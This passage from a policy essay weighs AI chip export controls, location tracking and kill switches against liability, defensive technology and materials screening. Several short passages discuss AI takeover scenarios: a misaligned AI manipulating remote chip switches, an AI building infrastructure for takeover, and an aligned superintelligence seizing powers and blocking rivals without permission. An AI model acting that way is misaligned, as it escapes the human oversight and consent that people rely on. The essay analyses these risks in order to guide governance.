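Monitoring works only if the requests pass through a company's servers, so it would miss a plotter who runs an open-weight model on his own server. Barak also wants identity checks on customers, and he acknowledges that monitoring threatens privacy. His proposal would replace some controls on chips but add to the controls on AI services.

### Defence that doesn't depend on the model

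In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences further from the model. An email filter or a browser that blocks fraudulent websites protects people whether a person or an AI wrote the message, and whichever model the scammer used. They call their strategy resilience, which means preparing society to withstand harm and limit the damage.

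They reject nonproliferation, their term for policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, including export controls on hardware. They think such policies will fail because the knowledge needed to build powerful AI is widespread and the cost of building it keeps falling. They also think these policies make society more brittle, since everyone comes to depend on a few models and on a single barrier, the limits on access. If many services use the same model, an attacker who finds a weakness in it can exploit them all, as computer worms did with Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

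Their later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), offers fuzzers as a precedent. These programs bombard software with unusual input until something breaks, and they have found flaws on a superhuman scale for years. Anyone can download one, and defenders made them part of routine testing. The precedent is encouraging but imperfect, because a person usually still has to turn a weakness found by a fuzzer into an attack, whereas an AI agent may be able to find the weakness and exploit it.

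Kapoor and Narayanan consider the chip export controls a modest intervention but argue that nonproliferation can delay the spread of dangerous abilities by a few months at most. That estimate depends on developers continuing to publish capable open-weight models.

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants to speed up technologies that favour defence without giving more power to a central authority. In *d/acc: one year later* (Buterin, 2025), he imagines an epidemic in 2042. People carry air testers that can detect the new virus after a software update, and most buildings already filter their air. Instructions for a vaccine are due within weeks, and any modern medical facility can follow them. About 60 per cent of people follow their testers' instructions to wear masks and isolate, and the epidemic ends within two months.

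Buterin makes a similar argument in *My response to AI 2027* (2025), which criticises *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast in which misaligned AI wipes out humanity. He objects that the forecast gives one side extraordinary technology and leaves everyone else with today's. If AI can cure cancer by 2029, as the forecast supposes, people should also have much better protection against disease. This is a fair objection to any forecast in which only the attacker's technology improves. It is stronger if alignment is solved, because defenders can then trust the AI systems that design their protection.

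### Software and disease

Software is the more hopeful case. Once someone has written a patch, a supplier can send it to millions of machines overnight. Defenders also benefit from having a capable model first, as Anthropic's staged release of Mythos showed. AISI estimates that open-weight models lag by four to seven months on cyber skills, which is roughly how long that advantage lasts.

Many organisations need longer than that to install a repair. Barak gives the example of MD5, a method for checking that nobody has altered a file. Researchers knew of weaknesses in it in 1996, practical attacks appeared in 2004, and many systems still used it in 2020. Suppose 10,000 hospitals and clinics use a faulty program and 95 per cent of them repair it within four months. An attacker who then obtains a capable open-weight model still has 500 targets and can try the same attack on all of them with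 little extra effort. Aligned AI could install many of the repairs itself, but it would need each organisation's permission, and a hospital may hesitate to restart a machine that monitors its patients.

A biological attack is harder to carry out because it takes materials, equipment and the practical skill that the novices in the laboratory trial lacked. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore want better screening of synthetic biology orders, tracking of dangerous materials, and tests in which trusted experts look for gaps. All three measures can start now and would work whichever AI model the attacker used.

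If an attacker does release a dangerous virus, defence becomes much slower, because it has to reach people and buildings. Suppose each infected person would infect three others. If air filters halve transmission, and masks and isolation cut the rest by 40 per cent, each person infects

3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 others,

and the epidemic dies out. If the virus is about as contagious as measles and each person would infect 15 others, the same measures leave 4.5 and the epidemic keeps growing. Stopping it would take a reduction of more than 93 per cent.

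There is much less evidence for biological defence than for software repair, and Covid-19 provides evidence both for and against it. Barak takes the pandemic as proof that governments can mobilise quickly and enforce harsh measures. Buterin recalls that the World Health Organization refused for years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne, which is why air filters are worth buying. Software repair works but reaches some people too late, while much of the biological defence Buterin describes does not yet exist on the necessary scale.

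### What if some attacks are too easy?

Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, imagines a member of a doomsday cult asking a superintelligent AI to design a virus that spreads like measles, kills like Ebola and evades known vaccine techniques. An aligned system may refuse, but Nielsen expects others to build or modify systems that won't. He therefore calls alignment a subsidiary goal. In his view, the main danger is the destructive power that superintelligent systems give their users, which remains whether or not people keep control of the systems.

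Nielsen's argument builds on Nick Bostrom's 2019 "vulnerable world" hypothesis that, at some level of technology, civilisation will be devastated by default. Nielsen considers a more extreme possibility, a "recipe for ruin": something cheap and easy to make that could kill most of humanity. Nobody knows of one, but his candidates include mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of normal molecules. Some scientists fear immune systems would not recognise them.

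Nielsen uses fire to show that something cheap can do great damage, which many people find hard to believe. Anyone can start a fire for nothing, yet in 2014 the United States spent an estimated $273 billion on protection against fire and still lost $55 billion. Societies have learned to live with fire, but they had thousands of years to do so. Nielsen worries that AI could reveal something far more destructive with much less warning.

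Barak rejects the vulnerable world hypothesis. As long as aligned superintelligent systems dominate, he expects them to discover any dangerous technology first, which would give people time to prepare. He adds that the difficulty of an attack probably rises faster than its size, since killing a thousand people at once is harder than killing the same number in many small attacks. This seems right for bombs and guns but is less convincing for a contagious virus, because the attacker has to cause only the first few infections.

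The comparison with North Korea also has a weakness. Its government is restrained largely by fear of retaliation, and no country has a dependable defence against its bombs. Such fear might not restrain a group that wants the world to end. Nielsen describes Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s and whose leaders tried to bring about the apocalypse. By one historian's account, police found that the cult had enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people, but its attacks killed only dozens. Nielsen fears that AI would supply the competence such groups lack. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) likewise warns that widely available AI hackers and virologists would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe.

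Nobody can yet settle whether defensive AI, law and stronger institutions could replace the controls. Nielsen says that he and an acquaintance he respects have opposite intuitions about the vulnerable world and that neither can prove the other wrong. If a recipe for ruin exists, better defences in every other field won't help much. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* similarly argues that hostile AI could defeat a whole system of defences by winning in one field. It adds that only the defenders' AI has to obey the law.

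Nielsen's argument gives only limited support to chip controls. It shows that aligned AI may not be enough protection, but air filters or laboratory controls could provide the rest. Nielsen mainly recommends building up governance and defences outside the AI companies. He also suspects that much alignment research makes matters worse, because it makes AI easier to sell and so speeds up its development. This is a serious objection to how companies reach aligned superintelligence, but it has little bearing on what governments should do afterwards.

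### Late and uneven protection

Buterin prefers defences that "armor the sheep" to those that "hunt down all the wolves". Kokotajlo (2025), who co-wrote *AI 2027*, agrees in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* where there is a choice, but points out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because nobody can go through life in body armour. He also thinks slower defenders might be unable to overcome a six-month lead. Tom Davidson replied in the same discussion that a six-month delay seems tolerable, since an AI would need years to build the physical infrastructure for a takeover. Davidson's argument is weaker against an attacker that needs only a laboratory rather than factories.

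Another participant, Eliezer Yudkowsky, asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of delusions that chatbots had encouraged, before those delusions became a problem. Aligned AI makes defences cheaper to build, but people still have to decide which ones to fund, and they may not do so in time.

A regional hospital may never receive the protection from defensive AI that a bank does. *The dual use gap* lists small organisations, local governments and the volunteers who maintain free software among those who may not benefit. An attacker can try one method on thousands of weak targets, while defenders have to make their protection work on each target's mix of old and new equipment.

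Kapoor and Narayanan accept much of this. They list schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as under-defended, and they want public money to test and repair those systems. They also concede that resilience requires many agencies to work together, which they think the US federal government does badly. Their case therefore depends on institutions whose record they call underwhelming. They conclude that governments should improve to avoid more drastic measures later. But a government choosing between policies has to compare chip controls with the resilience it is likely to get.

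### Liability and locked cupboards

Courts can make dangerous behaviour expensive without anyone deciding in advance which chips or models to restrict. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil, a legal scholar, explains that lawsuits work well when harm falls on identifiable people. A driver who has to pay for hitting someone will drive more carefully. Pollution harms everyone a little, so a tax suits it better. The Institute for Law & AI expects most AI harm to be more like a car accident than pollution, because victims can often trace it to a particular system and its developer.

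Buterin prefers liability to any restriction on hardware. He would mainly hold users liable, since they decide what a system does, but he also considers liability for the companies that develop or provide it. More unusually, he proposes holding the owners of equipment liable if an AI takes it over and uses it in a catastrophe. The hospital and anyone else whose computers are worth hijacking would then have a financial reason to repair them.

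Liability deters too little when the harm could exceed what the defendant owns. Suppose a company worth $2 billion releases a system with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the company can lose only what it owns, so its expected loss is $2 million. Liability therefore gives it reason to spend only $2 million on prevention, even though society would benefit if it spent hundreds of times as much. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap, but probably no insurer could cover the full trillion. Buterin also acknowledges that liability doesn't apply to armies, which he considers the most likely source of a catastrophe with superintelligent AI. Someone who used AI to seize the state would also control the courts, and so could escape liability.

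Controls on physical materials take effect before any harm is done. A company that makes DNA to order can check whether a requested sequence belongs to a dangerous virus, and a chemical supplier can ask why a new customer wants the ingredients of a nerve agent. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that any protection against bioterrorists who don't use AI will also protect people from those who do. The table compares these measures with chip controls.

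| Measure | Works best against | What escapes it | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Carelessness by companies with money to lose | Armies, anonymous users, damage beyond a company's means | Companies and their insurers |
| Control of dangerous materials | Biological, chemical and nuclear weapons | Fraud, cyberattacks, seizure of power | Suppliers and laboratories |
| Finding and repairing software flaws | Cyberattacks | Organisations that repair too slowly | Software makers and users, or the state |
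| Chip controls | Large training runs, huge numbers of copies | Harm that needs few chips | Chip makers and their customers |

For biological weapons, controls on materials probably give more protection for their cost than chip controls do. They work even against someone who uses an open-weight model, and more efficient AI doesn't make a dangerous ingredient easier to buy. They also don't depend on how widely alignment is solved. For everyday fraud and most accidents, filters, spending limits and liability are clearly better than chip controls. Chip controls come closest to matching the alternatives for harm that takes a great deal of computing power, such as a plot that needs millions of AI copies, because the other measures are weakest there.

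The alternatives aren't always cheaper than the controls. IAPS estimates that the servers for a worldwide system of chip location checks would cost at most $12.5 million a year. Protecting every hospital, school and power grid would cost far more, but it would also reduce harm from burglars, faulty software and natural epidemics, whereas location checks are useful only for finding chips.

### Buterin's emergency brake

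Buterin distrusts central control, but if he became convinced that liability was not enough, he would want a hardware control that could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years. His reason, quoted in Windows Central's *Vitalik Buterin proposes a global soft pause button to cut AI*, is that a year of "wartime mode" could be worth a hundred years of complacent work.

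In one version, manufacturers would put a secure component into industrial AI chips but not into consumer devices. To keep running, the chips would need signatures every week from three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. If any of the three declined to sign, all the chips would stop. The signatures would not be tied to particular chips, so the bodies could not authorise one machine without authorising all the others. Buterin wants this feature because ordinary rules tend to exempt armies.

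Buterin designed the brake for use when an AI close to superintelligence begins to act dangerously. People don't run on chips, so a general shortage of computing power gives them an advantage over such an AI. The brake is much less useful against a human attacker who needs few chips. Suppose defenders have 1,000 units of industrial computing power and attackers have 10 units in consumer machines. A 99 per cent cut in industrial computing power leaves the defenders with 10 units too, so they lose their hundredfold advantage.

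If alignment is solved only at the frontier, the brake would be most useful against a less careful developer's system or a very large plot. It would do harm if defenders were relying on their own AI when it was applied. If alignment is solved everywhere, the brake loses most of its purpose unless somebody starts training a system with worse aims. Buterin calls both liability and the brake stopgaps, because a task that needs a supercomputer today may run on a laptop five years later. He would use the time they provide to build the defences he prefers.

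### Would an aligned superintelligence police everything?

Some people expect an aligned superintelligence to make all these arrangements unnecessary. It could work out from scattered evidence who was building a dangerous system or a weapon, and stop them. It might do this with far fewer mistakes than a human agency and without inspecting thousands of harmless companies.

A defensive AI would need information such as chip sales, electricity use and traffic between data centres to notice a secret training run. To stop the run, it would need the power to cut off the electricity, suspend the account or disable the chips. A government that gave it this information and power would have introduced infrastructure controls and put an AI in charge of them. The controls might be better run and less intrusive, but somebody would still have to build them into the chips and data centres.

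The superintelligence might instead rely on persuasion. A careless developer who can already use an excellent aligned system has less reason to build a second one, and a good argument might convince him not to. Argument probably wouldn't convince the doomsday cultist, or a government that wants its own AI because it doesn't trust the existing one. If the superintelligence only shields people from attacks, without policing anyone, its success again depends on whether defence can keep up with attack.

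An aligned superintelligence could also take the necessary powers without permission and prevent anyone from building a rival. Nielsen observes that unless the organisation behind such a system "rises to totalitarian dominance", other parties will build their own and some of them will come into conflict. A monopoly might prevent this, and if it were reliably benign, separate chip controls would be unnecessary. But that assumes much more than solved alignment, because whoever controlled the monopoly would need to have good aims and keep them, and nobody else could ever gain the means to retrain the system. Under someone with worse aims, the same monopoly would be the seizure of power that makes aligned AI dangerous.

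Some people who expect a great deal from aligned AI still don't want such a monopoly. Kokotajlo thinks the most powerful AI systems must always be aligned, but he wants countries to regulate their development together, in an arrangement he compares to the UN Security Council. Barak wants AI to follow rules that people write, and doesn't want an AI to conclude that a benevolent AI dictatorship would be best for humanity. A system aligned in his sense would police data centres only if people had told it to and given it the means.

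## What dangers do the controls themselves create?

Anyone with the power to police the world's data centres could also abuse that power. If alignment is solved at the frontier, most of the remaining danger comes from people who command a great deal of AI, and someone who can switch off everyone else's chips may be the most dangerous of them. The controls can also expose private information, break down, and burden small companies and poor countries far more than large companies and rich countries.

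### Power over everyone who needs the chips

Suppose a small country runs its hospitals and tax office with AI systems on 20,000 chips, and each chip needs a new licence every month from an agency abroad. The two governments quarrel over fishing rights, and an official at the agency remarks that next month's licences may be late. That remark alone gives the small country a strong reason to give way. Its AI systems can't run without the licences, even if they are perfectly aligned with it.

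A supplier that refuses to sell new chips has power over its customers, but the chips they already own keep working for years. A licence system gives the issuer power over those chips too. Short licences limit how long a smuggler can use the chips, but they also give an honest country less time to find a substitute if the issuer refuses to renew.

A government that can disable chips by letting their licences lapse could also use that power at home. A president planning a coup could let the licences of courts, newspapers and the opposition lapse while keeping the army's chips running. Solving alignment everywhere might not prevent this. AI systems would presumably refuse to help with the coup, but the server that issues licences is ordinary software that signs whatever its owner tells it to.

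Kellerman writes in *This Chip will Self-Destruct* that tracking and disabling AI chips would mean "an enormous transfer of power to one actor". He compares the problem with that of the many allies that fly the F-35, an American fighter jet. The jet has no secret kill switch, despite rumours, but the allies depend on American maintenance, software updates and intelligence, which the United States could withhold. He also thinks Europe could not quickly escape one actor's control of its chips. The EU has committed €43 billion to raising its share of world chip manufacturing from 10 to 20 per cent by 2030, but he cites an estimate that it will reach only 11.7 per cent.

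The danger from remote kill switches is mostly hypothetical so far. Sharma (2026), in *'Kill switch'*, knows of no widely documented case in which a chipmaker admitted to remotely disabling customers' chips over an export violation. This is only mildly reassuring, because chips on general sale usually have no such switch.

Suppliers already use milder forms of pressure. *Nvidia закручивает гайки* (2026), a Russian article citing Bloomberg, reports that cloud companies in South-East Asia must join Nvidia's tracking system to become official partners, a status that gives them preferential access to its chips. The condition may help enforce the law, but a private company set it.

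### China's suspicions and Nvidia's objections

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors (hidden ways for outsiders to get into a device) in its H20 chip. The United States had let Nvidia resume sales of the chip to China about two weeks earlier, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking and unnamed American experts who supposedly said that Nvidia could already track its chips and disable them remotely. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) adds that the regulator asked Nvidia for supporting documents. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

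Neither report contains evidence of a backdoor, and China has its own chip industry to promote, so the accusation proves little about the H20. But it suggests that just proposing to track chips can make foreign customers distrust them.

Nvidia also objects to any built-in means of disabling its chips. The company argues in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that a kill switch would be a permanent flaw that owners could not remove and hackers would try to exploit. It notes that its processors run in CT scanners and air-traffic radar as well as data centres, and compares the switch to a remote control for a car's parking brake that the dealer keeps after the sale.

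The main precedent Nvidia cites is the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. It let the government read encrypted messages, but researchers found flaws that could let others tamper with the system. The government later abandoned it.

CAIS Action Fund supports the American tracking bill, and its paper *The Chip Security Act* replies that a location check is quite different because it reads none of the owner's data, cannot stop the chip and needs only a software update. This seems right, and Nvidia's own behaviour supports it. Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location To Tackle Trafficking* (2025) reports that the company introduced location tracking and confirmed that the service had no kill switch. Nvidia's objections to licences and remote disabling are therefore much stronger than its objections to location checks,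 which are weak.

The CAIS Action Fund overstates its case, however, when it says that the Chip Security Act forbids kill switches. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (Huizenga, 2025), the August 2025 draft of the act, says only that nothing in it requires the Commerce Secretary to demand one. It also directs the Secretary to study ways of preventing "unauthorized use" and to require any improvements the study identifies. A future Secretary might take that as permission to require a kill switch.

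This is a reasonable worry, because the bill's August draft went further. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* describes how that draft would have had the Commerce Department consider mechanisms that check a chip's work, slow it down or disable it. FDD Action (2026), which supports the bill, describes the March 2026 version as ensuring that the required mechanisms do not affect how chips function. If the final law clearly says so, it will offer much better protection than the August draft.

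### When the safety measure breaks

Suppose an agency renews the licences of two million chips every Sunday night, and a faulty update to its software puts the wrong year on the new licences. The chips reject the licences and stop. By Monday morning, the failure has disrupted hospitals, banks and payroll companies that share nothing except their type of chip. Without the licence system, a fault at one of them would probably have left the others working.

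An attacker could cause the same outage by stealing the agency's signing key and using it to send false instructions. Sastry and colleagues add that a misaligned AI might manipulate a remote switch to disable computing infrastructure. Solving alignment everywhere would remove that last danger, but an error such as a wrong year could still cause an outage. The outage could also do more harm if people had come to trust AI, because more hospitals would depend on AI and fewer would have staff ready to take over.

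Chips could keep working for two weeks after a licence expired, which would give the agency time to correct most mistakes. But a buyer who had smuggled 10,000 chips into a forbidden country could use them for those two weeks too. At the chip speed assumed earlier, they could perform about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in that time, slightly more than the European threshold. A longer grace period would make outages less dangerous but give smugglers more computation. Location checks avoid this problem because they never stop a chip.

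### What the monitors learn

A regulator that collected confidential details from every leading AI developer would be an attractive target for spies. Developers increasingly keep secret how much computing power they used to train their best models. A rival that learned the figure would know roughly how much it had to spend to catch up. Sastry and colleagues note that even within a company, only a few employees may know some of the details a regulator would want.

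Location data reveal much less. The CAIS Action Fund points out that operators already record each chip's power use, which could reveal more about a company's work than the chip's location does. TRT World reports that security specialists think location checks can be done without compromising customers' confidentiality. Still, a list of every chip's location would show how much computing power each owner has, which could help thieves or a foreign army choose targets.

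The CAIS Action Fund says companies would hold the location data and report only suspected diversion or tampering. But the August 2025 draft also allows the Commerce Secretary to keep a record of every covered product's location and current user, which would amount to a government register. Kellerman adds that even without such a register, the government could subpoena the companies' location data.

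Solving alignment at the frontier could make the records collected under these controls more dangerous. An agency that collects too much information today may not have enough staff to read it. An AI system aligned with the agency could read all of it, combine it with other records and pick out, say, every company that rents computing power to an opposition newspaper.

### Unequal costs and outdated rules

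Suppose the controls cost every cloud company $2 million a year in staff, audits and paperwork. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.02 per cent of it on compliance, while a company with $10 million would spend 20 per cent and might close. If many small companies close, customers depend on fewer providers, and a government needs to pressure fewer of them. Sastry and colleagues mention a further worry, that even a high threshold for checks could eventually cover much of the industry as companies use more computing power.

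The August 2025 draft of the Chip Security Act is also easier on American companies. A company headquartered in the United States could meet the tracking requirement by certifying that it still has its chips under secure control, while a Malaysian company would need something like regular audits or timed signals.

Large companies can also influence the rules. Eastland reports that in 2025 Nvidia led a successful lobbying effort, backed by the White House, to remove from the annual defence bill a measure that would have given American companies first claim on AI chips. Nvidia was blocking a control rather than using one against its rivals, but a small cloud company in Jakarta would hardly have had the same influence.

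The best counterargument is that tracking might let poorer countries buy more chips. According to the CAIS Action Fund, a government that cannot track chips has to restrict exports broadly or tolerate smuggling. The American rule of November 2026 is one such broad restriction, and an honest buyer in Malaysia might well prefer a location check to that. But the buyer will benefit only if the United States relaxes its restrictions in return, and under the August draft officials would merely recommend ways to do so.

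Rules can also stay in force after they stop serving their purpose. The draft has no expiry date, and the yearly reviews of new security mechanisms would end about five years after it became law. Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing controls at least once a year, because changes in technology can make a threshold too strict or too loose. They cite American rules on dangerous pathogens, which require officials to review the list of controlled agents at least every two years.

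An expiry date would be a stronger safeguard than a review, because legislators would have to vote to keep the controls. This would matter most if alignment were solved everywhere, since much of the original reason for the controls would be gone but the agency running them would still have its staff and powers.

### Which protections already exist

Some protections need only a well-written law, while others depend on hardware that nobody has yet built.

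| Protection | What it mainly prevents | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on which chips and users the rules cover | Intrusion on ordinary users | Already part of export rules |
| Courts, inspectors, whistle-blower protection and regular reviews | Abuse and outdated rules | Ordinary legal tools, available now |
| Open designs | Hidden backdoors | Some components exist, but not a complete system for AI chips |
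| Shared control of the switch | Abuse by a single party | The cryptography exists, but its use on AI chips is a proposal |
| A device that cannot spy on its owner | Secret monitoring | A design with unsolved problems |

Limiting the scope of controls can protect many people. Sastry and colleagues estimate that in 2022 AI chips for data centres made up less than 1 per cent of high-end chips and less than one in 400,000 of all chips. Rules for data-centre chips can therefore leave out phones, laptops and games consoles. The August 2025 draft also leaves out chips not marketed for AI data centres, which would probably exempt most of the scanners and radar systems that Nvidia is worried about. But these exemptions protect only people's own devices and equipment. A data-centre shutdown would still affect a patient whose hospital relies on AI running there.

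Open designs let outsiders look for backdoors. Aarne and Petrie name OpenTitan, seL4 and Caliptra as open projects that could supply parts of a trustworthy system. They warn that inspection might not find everything, since people have long suspected the NSA of putting subtle weaknesses into two encryption standards. Weaknesses in physical protections such as sealed enclosures might be even harder to spot.

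Aarne and Petrie suggest that two blocs that distrust each other could each supply a security processor for the same device. The device would lock if the two processors disagreed, so neither bloc could secretly use a backdoor in its own. The second processor might raise the cost of the security measures from 5 per cent of the chip's cost to 10 per cent. It would also mean that an innocent bug in either processor could lock the device.

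In *flexHEG*, a talk about the flexible guarantees described earlier, Davidad wants a chip's owner to be able to trust that the device will never help an authority spy on them, whatever updates it later receives. The device should work even if data can flow in but not out. For example, it could work out its location from satellite signals without sending anything back. Davidad also rules out any secret means of shutting a chip down.

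These requirements would do more for privacy than for the balance of power. Davidad deliberately leaves the authority able to block computations, as long as it discloses the rules. He also wants the rules to be changeable about every ten minutes, which would help in an emergency but would let a bad rule spread just as fast. His best answer is that governments could permanently give up a power through an update that rules out certain future restrictions. He does not think all the technical problems are solved.

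Legal safeguards can start sooner. A court can stop an official from withholding a company's licence out of spite. But legal safeguards, like liability, can't stop a president who controls the courts, which is the main reason to divide control of the switch itself.

### How many parties should have to agree?

Sastry and colleagues compare shared control to the locks on nuclear weapons, which require more than one authorised person. The right number of people depends on how often they would wrongly agree to a shutdown and how often they would fail to agree to a necessary one.

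All the numbers here are invented. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each year that somebody uses an enormous amount of computing power to cause a $1 trillion loss, which averages $10 billion a year. A switch that can disable the chips would prevent half of this, or $5 billion, if the people in charge always used it when they should. But suppose each party approves a justified shutdown only 90 per cent of the time, and a wrongful shutdown, whether from abuse or error, costs $100 billion.

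With one party in charge, the switch prevents an average loss of 0.9 × $5 billion = $4.5 billion a year. It breaks even if the yearly chance of a wrongful shutdown is

$4.5 billion / $100 billion = 4.5 per cent.

The table adds the assumption that each party has an independent 10 per cent chance each year of approving a wrongful shutdown.

| Parties who must all agree | Misuse loss prevented per year | Break-even chance of wrongful shutdown | Assumed chance | Net result per year |
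|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4.5 billion | 4.5% | 10% | −$5.5 billion |
| 2 | $4.1 billion | 4.1% | 1% | +$3.1 billion |
| 3 | $3.6 billion | 3.6% | 0.1% | +$3.5 billion |
| 5 | $3.0 billion | 3.0% | 0.001% | +$3.0 billion |

Each additional party slightly lowers the break-even point, because someone is more likely to block a justified shutdown. But it lowers the chance of a wrongful shutdown much more, so the switch becomes worthwhile with two parties. If all five parties must agree, the refusals cost more than the extra safety is worth. Requiring any four of five parties to agree does better than any row in the table, with a net result of about +$4.5 billion, because one refusal no longer blocks a justified shutdown.

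This works only if the parties are independent. Five allied governments might all approve the same abuse, and one bug in the software that counts their votes could cause a shutdown that none of them wanted. The switch prevents at most $5 billion in losses a year, so if the yearly chance of such a shared failure is above 5 per cent, no number of parties can make the switch worthwhile. If the wrongful shutdown helps somebody seize a state, and that is as bad as the $1 trillion catastrophe, the limit falls to 0.5 per cent. Nobody can estimate the chance of a coup that precisely, so anyone who fears one has good reason to oppose the switch even with five parties in charge.

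It also matters whether the parties must agree to stop the chips or to keep them running. In Buterin's emergency brake, the chips need signatures from all three international bodies, so any one of them can stop everything. If each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly refusing to sign, the chance of a wrongful shutdown is

1 − 0.9³ = 27.1 per cent.

This would cost $27.1 billion a year on average, more than five times the losses the switch could prevent. Three bodies would break even only if each had less than about a 1.7 per cent chance of wrongly refusing.

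If stopping the chips requires the parties to agree on an order, a hostile owner could disconnect the chips before the order arrived. A licence that expires unless at least two of five parties renew it would avoid this, because disconnected chips would stop when the licence ran out. However, stopping the chips would then require at least four parties to refuse renewal, so two allied governments could keep each other's chips running, whatever they were using them for.
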